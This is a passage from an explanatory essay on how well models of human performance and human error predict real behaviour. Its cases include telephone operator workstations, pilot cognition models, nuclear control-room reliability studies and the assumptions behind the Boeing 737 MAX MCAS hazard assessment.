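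*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) predicted the effect with a GOMS model. GOMS stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules, where "operators" are elementary actions such as reading a word or pressing a key. The paper's version allows actions to overlap, since a telephone operator can listen, read and type at once. The analyst charts all the actions and finds the critical path, the chain of actions that determines how long the call takes. Removing a keystroke shortens the call only if the keystroke is on that path.

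Gray and colleagues modelled 15 types of call. They based their models of the old workstation on videotapes of an operator handling scripted calls, and their models of the new one on the manufacturer's specifications. Meanwhile, the company ran a four-month trial with real customers. The final analysis covered 72,390 calls by 46 operators, half of whom used each workstation. The modellers did not use the trial data to build their models, so their predictions were blind, meaning they were fixed before the modellers saw the outcome data.

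The models predicted that the new workstation would be 0.63 seconds slower per call. In the trial, once the operators had got used to it, it was 0.65 seconds slower, which would have cost the company almost $2 million a year. A simple calculation based on the keystrokes saved and the faster display had predicted that calls would be 18.6% shorter, saving $12.2 million a year.

The models also explained the result. Operators need only the first line on the screen to greet a caller, and the new workstation took 0.57 seconds longer to show it. Many of the keystrokes it saved had not lengthened calls, because operators had made them while talking or waiting. In one type of call, the new procedure moved a keystroke from the start, where it caused no delay, to the end, where it made the call longer.

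This is a clear success for a human performance model on a question that mattered to the people who asked it, but the agreement to within 0.02 seconds is partly luck. The models underestimated the average call by a little over 4%, or about 0.8 seconds, on both workstations. That error is larger than the difference between the workstations, but it cancelled out when Gray and colleagues subtracted one prediction from the other.

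Predictions for single types of call were much worse. They were wrong by up to 63%, and eight of the 15 missed by more than 20%, the limit earlier researchers had proposed for a useful engineering model. Gray and colleagues had used only one scripted call of each type, and in one script a talkative customer made the call almost twice as long as usual. The company cared about the average, in which these errors largely cancelled. Someone forecasting harm might care about one type of call, such as a call for an ambulance, and could not count on errors cancelling.

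The models described expert operators. In the first month of the trial, when operators were not yet expert, the new workstation was 7.1% slower than the old one, compared with a predicted 4.2%. Telephone operators learn quickly because they handle hundreds of calls a day, whereas a pilot may meet a particular emergency only once in a career.

### Simulating how a pilot thinks

Predicting errors requires some account of how people make them, and cognitive architectures can supply one. The best known is ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), which Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2013) describe in *Modeling and Evaluating Pilot Performance in NextGen*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

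An ACT-R model contains facts and if-then rules. The program picks a rule that matches what the simulated person currently sees, remembers and wants, and carries it out. That changes the situation, and the cycle repeats. The model gives each step a fixed or calculated duration, based on psychological experiments. Memories can fade or get confused with similar ones, so the simulated person can fail to recall an instruction or recall the wrong one. A simulated pilot who has to turn left at the third taxiway may therefore miss the turn, or turn left at the second.

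MIDAS (Man-machine Integration Design and Analysis System), developed at NASA, simulates a pilot together with the cockpit and the surrounding events. The analyst supplies the pilot's goals, procedures and knowledge, and the program computes what the pilot notices, remembers and does during the flight. It also estimates workload by combining the demands each task makes on seeing, hearing, thinking and moving.

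Recent versions of MIDAS predict where the pilot looks using a model called SEEV, short for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Pilots look more often at a display that stands out, changes quickly or matters to the task, and less often at one that takes effort to reach. This is one of the better-tested parts of pilot modelling. *Human Performance Models of Pilot Behavior*, by Foyle, Hooey and colleagues, reports a study of eight pilots in which SEEV accounted for 85% of the variation in how they divided their attention between five areas.

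The evidence for the workload estimates is weaker. Wickens and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between MIDAS's workload predictions and pilots' ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But the comparison covered only three phases of an approach to landing, with ratings from three pilots. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would show a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time.

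The researchers then used MIDAS to predict workload under a new procedure that made pilots responsible for keeping their distance from other aircraft. Nobody compared those predictions with data from pilots who flew the procedure, although this was where designers most needed a forecast.

### Five explanations of the same wrong turns

NASA asked five teams to model the same pilots, who had landed at a simulated Chicago O'Hare airport in poor visibility and then taxied to the gate along a route from air traffic control. With ordinary equipment, 18 two-pilot crews did this three times each and made 12 navigation errors in total, about one for every four or five runs. With an experimental set of displays that included a moving map, they made no navigation errors.

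NASA gave the teams descriptions of the errors, along with transcripts, the airport layout and the timing of events. Each team found a different source of error:

| Model | Main source of error |
|---|---|
| ACT-R | Pilots short of time use quick rules for choosing a turn, which work less well at O'Hare than elsewhere |
| ACT-R combined with a task simulator | Pilots forget an instruction or confuse it with another |
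| D-OMAR | Pilots turn the way they usually do, or the way that looks shortest |
| Air MIDAS (an early version of MIDAS) | Pilots have more to remember than working memory can hold |
| A-SA | Pilots look away, lose track of where they are and guess |

All five explanations are plausible, and several may be true at once, but the data were hardly enough to tell them apart. The ACT-R team reported a "qualitative similarity" between its simulated errors and the real ones, and the Air MIDAS team reported a consistent pattern. This means that the simulated pilots made recognisable kinds of mistake, but not necessarily as often as real pilots did or at the same intersections.

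Such a resemblance implies little about frequency, as the D-OMAR team's work shows. The team noticed that some crews had turned away from their gate, and suspected that habit was the cause. It then set up the simulation so that the first officer could not prompt the captain, which allowed the habitual turn to happen. A later look at the data supported habit as the cause, which makes the explanation more believable, but the simulation could not show how often first officers fail to prompt the captain.

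It would be unfair to call these failed predictions, because NASA wanted models that could help explain errors and suggest remedies, and had not asked the teams to predict the error rate or the share of each kind of error. One team's model, A-SA, did give error probabilities at four points on the route, with and without the new displays, but the team did not report how well these correlated with the actual errors.

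Twelve errors would have been too few for a strong test even if all five teams had predicted an error rate. If we treat the 54 runs as independent, with at most one error in each, the true rate could easily lie between 13% and 35%. Splitting the errors by cause or by intersection would leave only a few in each group.

### How many models anyone had checked

The taxi exercise was typical of research on pilot error. *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, by Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, reviewed models that might help regulators assess NextGen, a planned overhaul of US air traffic. The review found 160 articles containing 281 modelling efforts, of which 118 (42%) included some form of validation, meaning a comparison with data on pilots' performance. Checking that a program runs as intended, or that experts find its output sensible, counted only as verification.

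Some validation had been done for 67% of the models of manual control and 63% of the models of vision and attention, but for only 28% of the models of error and none of the seven models of communication. Among the most comprehensive models, simulations that covered more than three aspects of a pilot's work, only 24% had some validation.

Wickens and colleagues then examined the 25 articles on error, which described 17 separate modelling exercises. Nine of these contained data that could partly validate the model, but none contained a true quantitative validation, such as a correlation between predicted and observed error rates across several conditions.

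Some of those nine were weak even as qualitative checks. One set of papers tested SHERPA, a method for listing the errors people could make in a task, and found that students using it identified about 75% of the errors that expert pilots expected. Nobody flew the scenario, so the papers only compared one set of predictions with another. Another model implied that pilots under time pressure would correct the effects of an error instead of undoing the error. Its developers found that pilots had corrected the effects in 75% of 38 incident reports, but did not check whether those pilots had been under more time pressure than the others.

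Wickens and colleagues give two reasons for the lack of quantitative tests. The first is that errors are rare in aviation, so differences in error rate between conditions are hard to measure. Suppose a new display cuts the rate of an error from 1 in 1,000 opportunities to 1 in 2,000. An experimenter would need about 47,000 opportunities with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Simulator studies may involve only eight to ten pilots. Wickens and colleagues call validation nearly impossible for runway collisions, which one Dutch model simulates in detail.

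The second reason is that errors have different causes. A memory model might be exactly right about memory and still predict too few wrong turns, because some crews misread a sign or looked at the wrong display. To test the model fairly, we would need to know which errors came from memory, and a record of wrong turns does not usually show that.

They propose modelling the conditions that lead to errors instead, such as high workload or lapses of attention, which are common enough to measure. This makes validation easier, but a regulator would still need to know how much a given rise in workload increases the chance of an accident, which even a well-tested workload model does not provide. Similarly, ImpactBench's scores for chatbot behaviour do not show how that behaviour affects users. Human reliability analysis tries to estimate error probabilities directly, and researchers have compared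 some of its estimates with the performance of control-room crews.

### What a fuller count changed

The longer report that Wickens and colleagues published in 2013 extended the search to 187 articles and examined six aspects of performance more closely, two of them together:

| What the models predict | Modelling efforts | Any validation | Quantitative validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot error | 17 | 9 | 0 |
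| Workload and multitasking | 33 | 14 | 11 |
| Situation awareness | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Use of automation | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Division of roles | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 93 | 37 (40%) | 17 (18%) |

The finding on pilot error did not change, but the figure for situation awareness, meaning how well pilots understand what is going on, fell from 58% of 12 efforts to 20% of 15. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the line between verification and qualitative validation is fuzzy, so these percentages are approximate.

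The longer report also gives two other reasons for the lack of validation. Projects run out of money before anyone tests the model, and researchers may publish only the predictions that agreed with the data. If so, the published comparisons make the models look better than they are. Wickens and colleagues note that the teams modeling taxi errors already had valuable data they could have used for validation.

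A model that has not been validated may still be accurate. Wickens and colleagues avoid calling any model "invalid" because that would mean it had repeatedly failed when tested. They also argue that tests of one ACT-R or MIDAS model give some confidence in others built with the same system. This is reasonable for the parts the models share, such as the time it takes to move the eyes, but less convincing for the goals and procedures that an analyst writes anew for each task.

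Their preferred measure, the correlation across conditions, also doesn't show whether the predicted error rates are too high or too low, which matters for harm forecasts. Suppose a model predicts error rates of 1%, 2% and 3% for three cockpit designs, and the true rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is perfect, and a designer could safely use the model to choose a cockpit, but an injury forecast based on the model would be too low by a factor of ten.

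When researchers did compare the models' predictions with pilots' decisions, the predictions were sometimes wrong in important ways. *Review of Pilot Performance and Pilot-Automation Interaction Models in Support of Nextgen* (Sebok and Wickens, 2013) describes an ACT-R model of how pilots choose between autopilot modes. Its predictions matched pilots' choices 20% of the time in one scenario and 60% in another. It correctly predicted the types of error pilots would make, but not that they would recover from them. A harm forecast based on that model would count errors that pilots had corrected.

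Another model, CASCaS, predicted that pilots would take slightly longer to deal with a message from air traffic control while approaching an airport than while cruising. Real pilots were faster during the approach. Experienced pilots explained that they have to work faster at that stage to get everything done. The model did not account for this adaptation.

The reviews end in 2013, so they do not cover later pilot models. In 2008, *Issues and Challenges in Human Performance Modeling in Aviation*, by Byrne, Allard and colleagues, described a gap between the most advanced models and engineering practice. The reviews show that a lack of evidence was part of the problem.

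### Fitting old data and predicting new data

Another weakness of many of the published comparisons is that the modellers had seen the data. Modellers who already know the results can make a model with enough adjustable parts match almost anything.

In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that a good fit is weak evidence for a theory unless we also know which results the theory could not have fitted. We also need to know how precise the data are and whether some other plausible result would have counted against the theory. Otherwise, the theory may fit only because it is flexible.

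A taxiing pilot can miss a turn or take a wrong one. ACT-R can produce both kinds of mistake, so an ACT-R model's errors could have resembled almost any set of errors that the crews might have made. A prediction that most errors would happen at two named intersections could have failed, so its success would have been stronger evidence for the model than such a resemblance.

Sebok and Wickens describe a case in which prediction and fitting are easy to confuse. The CASCaS model predicted that a pilot who repeatedly checked new routes and found nothing wrong would gradually stop checking. One real pilot did stop, but began checking again after a prompt that seemed related, which the model had not predicted. The researchers then added an effect of context, and the revised model was right about when the pilot checked in 23 of 24 trials. The original prediction was a real test, which the model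 partly passed, but the 23 of 24 figure shows how well the researchers could account for one pilot's behaviour after studying it.

CogTool, a design tool built on ACT-R, went through more revisions when its developers used it to predict whether pilots could enter a landing speed into a flight computer. The first version predicted that no pilot would get past the first step, because its vocabulary came from texts that represent a college student's knowledge. With an aviation vocabulary, the predicted success rate for that step rose to 10%. After further changes to represent what pilots know, the model predicted 92% success for the whole procedure. The developers considered this reasonably accurate because it matched the experience of one of them, who trained pilots, but they did not test it on pilots in a simulator. The final number may well be right, but because the developers kept changing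 the model until its output looked right, its agreement with their expectations is not evidence that it would work for another task.

Holding back some of the data for testing helps, but how much depends on which data the researchers hold back. Wickens and colleagues describe an Air MIDAS study that adjusted the model to four crews and then compared it with four others. It found no statistically significant difference between predicted and actual response times. With so few crews, even a large difference might not have been significant, and the study did not report the times themselves. Both groups also flew the same task, so the comparison could not show whether the model would work for a different one.

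The US Air Force Research Laboratory set a stricter test in its AMBR (Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation) project, which Kevin Gluck and Richard Pew described in a 2005 book. Several teams modelled people who were learning a simplified air traffic control task. The teams fitted their models to data from the learning phase, then predicted how the same people would do in a new condition before seeing the results. The models had matched the learning data well, but they were much less accurate in the new condition. The fit improved after the teams saw the new data and revised their models.

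Someone forecasting harm usually has data on existing products and has to predict what people will do with a new one. AMBR is closer to that situation than most of the pilot studies are. Project Ernestine shows that such forecasts can succeed, but it involved experts doing a routine task on a workstation that prevented many kinds of error.

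## Predicted human error rates compared with control-room crews

Most models of pilot error explain mistakes without estimating how often they happen. The nuclear industry needs error rates for probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often a power station will have a serious accident. Each assessment requires an error probability for every human task that affects the outcome, such as opening a valve within half an hour of a pump failure. Human reliability analysis (HRA) supplies these human error probabilities. Unlike the models of pilot error that Wickens and colleagues reviewed, HRA has been tested quantitatively, both against recorded error rates and against crews in simulators.

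### From a task description to a number

There are many ways to do the analysis. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, examined 35 methods for Britain's safety regulator and judged 17 of them potentially useful. One of the quickest is HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. The analyst first matches the task to one of nine general types, each with a base error probability. The analyst then goes through a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the maximum applies:

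factor = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

Bell and Holroyd give the example of restoring a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking. The base probability is 0.003, and the analyst finds three conditions that make it worse:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Judged proportion | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator is inexperienced | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The task requires the opposite of the usual technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
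| The operator misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The estimate is the product of the base probability and the factors:

0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4 = 0.11

Suppose another analyst thinks the unusual technique is only a minor problem and lowers its proportion from 1.0 to 0.2. Its factor falls from 6 to 2 and the estimate falls to about 0.04, although the task is the same. If this analyst also cut the other two proportions to a quarter of their values, the estimate would be about 0.012, roughly a tenth of the original. Bell and Holroyd warn that two people can get very different results from HEART, and that an analyst can count a condition twice if the task type's description already includes it.

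THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) takes much more work. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst breaks the task into steps, looks up each step's error probability in the handbook's tables, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The analyst then draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each step, and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure.

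THERP also has a rule for dependence between errors. An operator who has misread one gauge may have the wrong idea of what is happening and therefore misread the next one too. If p is the chance of an error on its own, the chance of that error after an earlier one depends on which of five levels the analyst chooses:

| Dependence | Chance of error after an earlier error | Result if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
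| Zero | p | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | about 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

The level of dependence can matter more than anything in the handbook's tables. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of skipping a step, and a colleague who checks the work has a 1% chance of overlooking the omission. An analyst who multiplies the two probabilities assumes zero dependence, perhaps without realizing it, and predicts that both will fail 1 time in 10,000. With high dependence, both fail about 1 time in 200.

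### Tests against recorded error rates

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 15 teams analyse the same tasks at a German nuclear plant. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes how the organisers tried to remove the causes of disagreement one at a time. At first, each team analysed routine test procedures in its own way, and the teams divided up the work so differently that nobody could compare their results. The organisers then told every team which failures to analyse, but the estimates still varied widely. Finally, they had every team analyse a single failure, in which an operator does not notice that a valve has failed to close, and supplied everything except the estimate itself. The spread narrowed, but considerable differences remained. Teams using the THERP method had sometimes looked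 in different tables, and often chose different entries from the same table.

The European exercise had no data on how often real operators made these errors, so it couldn't show which team was closest to the truth. In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan tested analysts' estimates against recorded error rates for 30 tasks from a database of human errors. All but one of the rates came from observations of working plants or simulators. Thirty analysts who did not know the rates had two days to estimate them. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quick method from the British nuclear industry.

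On average, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study that applied HEART to drug labels, gives the range as 60% to 87%. It also reports that 23 of the individual correlations between estimated and recorded rates were statistically significant. No method clearly outperformed the others.

A factor of ten is a generous standard. If people fail a task 1 time in 100, any estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 counts as correct. Someone who wrote down 1 in 100 for every task would be right about all tasks with error rates in that range without analysing any of them. The correlations are better evidence of skill, because an analyst can't achieve one by giving the same answer every time. Most analysts could tell, at least to some extent, which tasks were more prone to error. But more than a quarter of the estimates were off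 by more than a factor of ten, and Boring and colleagues report that the analysts judged their own accuracy poorly, and were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

Kirwan also excluded tasks in which people have to work out from their own knowledge what has gone wrong, the kind that matters most in an accident. The 30 tasks mostly involved carrying out maintenance.

HEART did reasonably well in a small test outside the nuclear industry. Maguire used it to estimate how often aircrew make errors in tasks such as landing and hovering, and its estimates were within a factor of ten of rates from US Army safety records. Maguire had to adjust those records for unreported errors, so the rates used for comparison were also partly estimates.

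### Fourteen crews and two kinds of accident

The International HRA Empirical Study tested predictions of how control-room crews would perform in accidents. Fourteen crews of licensed operators took part in 2006 at a nuclear power plant simulator in Halden, Norway. Each crew faced two kinds of accident, each in an easy and a hard version.

In one accident, a tube breaks inside a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water to make steam. The crew must work out which generator is leaking, isolate it, and then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the easy version, radiation alarms sound almost immediately. In the hard version, a steam pipe breaks at the same time and the radiation readings fail, so the crew loses the most obvious sign of the leak.

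In the other accident, the steam generators lose their water supply and can no longer carry heat away from the reactor. The crew has to start "bleed and feed", which means pumping water into the reactor and releasing it through relief valves. The procedure calls for this when the water level falls below 12% in two of the three generators. In the hard version, two of the three gauges stick slightly above 12% while the generators run dry, so a crew that follows the procedure literally will never start bleed and feed.

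*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* gives the number of crews that failed each task:

| Task | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency water injection | 0 of 14 | not tested |
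| Shut off a leaking relief valve in 5 minutes, indicator correct | not tested | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve in 5 minutes, indicator wrong | not tested | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start bleed and feed within 25 minutes after that | no data | 0 of 7 |

(Simulator problems reduced the number of crews in the second accident to ten.)

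Thirteen teams of analysts, using 13 methods between them, predicted how the crews would perform. Forester, Dang and colleagues explain in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods* that every team received the same description of the scenarios, the procedures, the simulator and the crews. When one team asked a question, all of them got the answer. For each task, a team gave an error probability, named the factors that would most affect performance, and described what the crews would do and where they would have difficulty.

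The organisers ranked the tasks by difficulty before they compared the predictions with the data. Several tasks had the same number of failures, so the organisers also considered near misses and visible struggles. The teams made blind predictions for the broken tube. Their predictions for the second accident were a weaker test because they had already discussed the results of the first.

### Disagreement, and too little fear of the hardest tasks

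After the organisers set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each task, the remaining estimates still differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 for the broken tube and about ten for the loss of water supply. No method was consistently too high or too low, so multiplying one method's results by a constant could not have fixed the problem.

Most teams recognised which tasks were hardest, but many still gave them error probabilities too low to fit the crews' results. For starting bleed and feed with the stuck gauges, nearly all the estimates were above 0.1, which is high for this field, but 7 of the 10 crews failed. Some analyses put all their estimates within a factor of ten of each other, hardly separating tasks that no crew failed from tasks that most crews failed. The estimates as a group showed no clear order among the five easiest tasks in the broken-tube accident.

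The relief valve is the clearest example. *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, by Liao, Bone and colleagues, describes a team that used ASEP, a shortened form of THERP, to estimate an error probability of 0.025 for the case in which the indicator wrongly showed the valve as closed. All seven crews failed. The team had not really distinguished this case from the one in which the indicator was right. Someone forecasting harm needs to know whether the crew will shut the valve in time, even if we might hesitate to call it human error when a false reading misleads them.

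This is partly because some methods let analysts leave a crew's thinking out of the estimate. Once a crew had found the correct emergency procedure, the analyst could assume that no more diagnosis was needed and count only the chance of carrying out a step wrongly. In SPAR-H, another of the methods, the base probability of error is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, so this choice alone lowers the starting probability tenfold. But the simulator crews were still interpreting readings and deciding what to do as they worked through the procedures. Some followed the wording even when it worked against a goal they understood well, for example by waiting for conditions to get worse so that a criterion would be met.

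ASEP's developer had defended its simplicity by saying that it would generally overestimate error. In the broken-tube accident, it underestimated error for one team because the simplified analysis left out the difficult part of the task.

More thorough methods described possible failures better, but did not always estimate their probabilities better. In MERMOS, a method from the French electricity company EDF, analysts write several short accounts of how a crew could fail and rate how probable each element is. Many of those elements occurred in the simulator, especially in the hard tasks, but the resulting probabilities still seemed to differ too little between tasks. Another team used ATHEANA, a method of searching for circumstances that could lead a crew into error. Its estimates for the broken tube mostly did not match the crews' results. The team then adjusted its analysis to what it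 had learned about these crews, and its estimates for the loss of water supply were very close. The improvement suggests that data on the people whose errors are being predicted can help a good deal, even when the data come from a different accident.

### Crews that failed and then recovered

Many teams, however, were far too pessimistic about the seven crews that had not started bleed and feed before the generators ran dry. All seven succeeded in the 25 minutes they had left. The teams tended to estimate a higher probability of failure for this second opportunity than for the first, although the crews had more time and clearer signs of trouble.

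The dependence rule contributed to this. Many teams assumed that a crew that had failed once was more likely to fail again. None considered that a first failure might make a second less likely, because standard practice does not allow for it. Under high dependence, the predicted chance of a second failure would have been at least 50%, so the chance of seven successes out of seven would have been less than 1%.

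Whether one error makes another more likely depends on what caused the first. A crew that has misunderstood the accident may go on misunderstanding it, but a crew waiting for a gauge to reach 12% may need only a little more time to realise the gauge is stuck. A rule based only on whether the first attempt failed would give both crews the same chance of a second error. The ACT-R model of autopilot choices that Sebok and Wickens reviewed had a similar weakness, since it predicted pilots' errors but not their recoveries.

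### What so few crews can show

If none of 14 crews fails a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19%, because at that rate 14 crews would all succeed about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.19)^14 ≈ 0.05

A Bayesian calculation, which combines the results with a weak starting assumption about the rate, gave an upper limit nearer 10%. The range below that limit spanned about three orders of magnitude, so estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would both have fallen inside it. Most predictions for the easier tasks therefore agreed with the data only in the sense that the data did not contradict them. By the standard that gave the 19% limit, it would take about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000.

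Repeated failures are much stronger evidence. If the ASEP team's figure of 0.025 for the misleading valve indicator had been right, and the crews were independent, the chance of all seven failing would have been about 1 in 160 billion. The same team probably overestimated the error rate for the second chance at bleed and feed, where it predicted 0.312 and no crew failed. We can't be nearly as sure of this, because at that rate all seven crews would succeed about 7% of the time.

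The failure counts do not apply directly to working plants. Some scenarios combined far more difficulties than most risk assessments include, because the researchers wanted to see how crews' performance varied. In several cases they also set stricter criteria for success than risk assessments normally use. The final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2014), limits its results mainly to control-room actions after a fault inside a plant running at full power.

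Chance also explains a little of the underestimation. The researchers identified the hardest tasks partly by counting failures, so a task was more likely to be classed among the hardest if its crews happened to do badly. But bad luck could not plausibly explain seven failures out of seven when the estimated probability of failure was 0.025.

### Several teams using the same method

In the Norwegian study, only one team used each method, with one exception, so the researchers could not easily tell a weak method from a weak analysis. In a later study at an American plant, at least two teams used each of four methods. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes how the nine teams predicted the performance of four crews on the plant's training simulator. The analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers.

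All four crews failed the hardest task, which was to stop the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water and start a backup pump in time to prevent a leak. The circulating pumps had lost their own cooling while the crews were busy with the many alarms set off by a failed electrical panel. After a loss of water supply, no crew failed to start bleed and feed, but three of the four failed to control a broken tube that followed. None of the three crews with usable data failed to deal with a broken tube when it was the only fault.

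Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, apart from some confusion about the order of the two hardest. Many again underestimated the error probability of the hardest task, which all four crews failed. Four crews is a very small sample, but if the true failure rate were below 47%, the chance of all four failing would be under 5%.

For most tasks, the error rates predicted by teams using the same method differed by a factor of ten or less. The teams made different decisions about how long each step would take, whether to count on a crew correcting its own mistakes, and how much to trust the trainers. Relying heavily on trainers' opinions sometimes made the predictions worse. One team misunderstood what counted as failure in one task.

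The teams disagreed most about the easiest task. All of them ranked it as the easiest, but their estimates of its error rate differed by a factor of about a thousand. Liao and colleagues suggest that analysts do not agree on how often people fail when conditions are good. The designers of the faulty machine relied on an estimate of this kind.

The teams' estimates for the other tasks varied less than they had in Norway. Some analysts had taken part in the earlier study and may have learned from it. They may also have found American crews easier to predict.

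### Is the ranking enough?

Many people who use HRA care less about the error probability than about what they learn while estimating it. If an analyst discovers that a stuck gauge could mislead a crew, the plant can fix the gauge whether the chance of failure is 0.03 or 0.3. The organisers of both crew studies gave more weight to the teams' descriptions than to their probabilities, partly because the studies had so few crews. Liao and colleagues note that outside reviewers of a plant's risk assessment, who cannot check every estimate in detail, concentrate on how the estimates compare with each other.

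Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, make a similar defence of HEART. They searched about 25,000 papers and found 180 with suitable data on what makes errors more likely. They kept 32 of HEART's 38 multipliers, raised the other six and added two conditions. In their view, any remaining doubt is about the size of the effects, not their existence or ranking. Time pressure, for instance, makes errors about 11 times as likely, and boredom about 1.4 times.

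This is useful support, but Williams invented the method and Williams's company helped pay for the work. Bell and Williams also kept any multiplier if they found no new evidence against it, so some of the 32 multipliers have little recent data behind them. They raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3.

The evidence on ranking is mixed. Kirwan's correlations and the American study are encouraging, but in the Norwegian study different methods put the tasks in different orders. In an experiment by Zimolong, 48 people ran a simulated factory under 12 sets of conditions, with an average error rate of 0.029. THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on an adjustment, and another method gave 0.037. These predictions were close to the observed average, but when judges ranked the 12 conditions by difficulty, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the actual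 order. They expected workload to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information mattered more. The judges were not experts in HRA, so trained analysts might have done better.

A good ranking of human tasks by error rate is enough to decide which one to redesign first. Deciding whether to replace the operator with an automatic cut-off, as in the example of the faulty machine, requires knowing the operator's actual error rate.

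### Language models as analysts

Because HRA takes so much expert time, researchers have begun using language models for parts of it. *KRAIL* (2024) proposes a system in which a language model estimates base error probabilities using IDHEAS-DATA, a collection of evidence on human error from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

A system like this could make the analysis more consistent. In the European exercise, people using THERP chose different table entries for the same failure, and a single model with fixed instructions might vary less. But the worst estimates in the crew studies had other causes, such as the assumption that a crew following a procedure no longer has to work out what is happening. Looking up base probabilities in a better way would not correct that assumption.

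Checking a language model's estimates only against those of other analysts can therefore miss errors about how crews perform. A model that gave 0.025 for the misleading valve indicator would have matched one expert team's estimate and been wrong about all seven crews. Researchers could compare a model's estimates with the failure counts from the two crew studies, but those counts have been public for years, so the model may have learned them in training. Its predictions would then not be blind.

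## Accidents in which the assumed human behaviour was wrong

The control-room studies showed that experts can badly misjudge how people will handle a fault, but nobody's safety depended on those predictions. Accident investigators study cases where safety did depend on such predictions. If they can examine the design documents as well as the recordings, they can sometimes trace a wrong assumption about people to the hazard estimate that relied on it.

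### Four assumptions about 737 MAX pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. While designing it, Boeing found that the engines pushed the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowers the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

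MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It lowered the nose in response to a high reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from the left sensor set off MCAS.

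The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions about pilots:

- They readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counter it with the normal controls and no special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
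- They act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by adjusting the stabilizer.
- They follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft.

Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, where its engineers made the stabilizer move as far and as fast as MCAS would move it. The pilots could feel the force on the control column, see a wheel turning beside them and tell that the nose was dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that could cause this movement. Such a reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the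 cockpit differ. The test therefore showed only how pilots respond to a moving stabilizer without these distractions.

### What the "major" rating allowed

Boeing rated the hazard as "major", partly because it expected pilots to respond in time. The rating determines how reliable the equipment has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance, sets these limits, which go back to the certification of Concorde:

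| Rating | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, or much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | The crew may be too busy to do its tasks reliably, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

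Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, as the "major" rating permits, and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew does not correct it. To keep such crashes below one in a billion flight hours, crews would have to fail less than once per 10,000 faults. Demonstrating this by the standard applied to the control-room crews would take about 30,000 simulator runs without a failure. Boeing did not have to estimate a failure rate, because the guidance allowed it to assume that pilots would respond correctly.

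In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. It had pilots assess the hazard again in a simulator, and it kept the same rating.

### What three crews did

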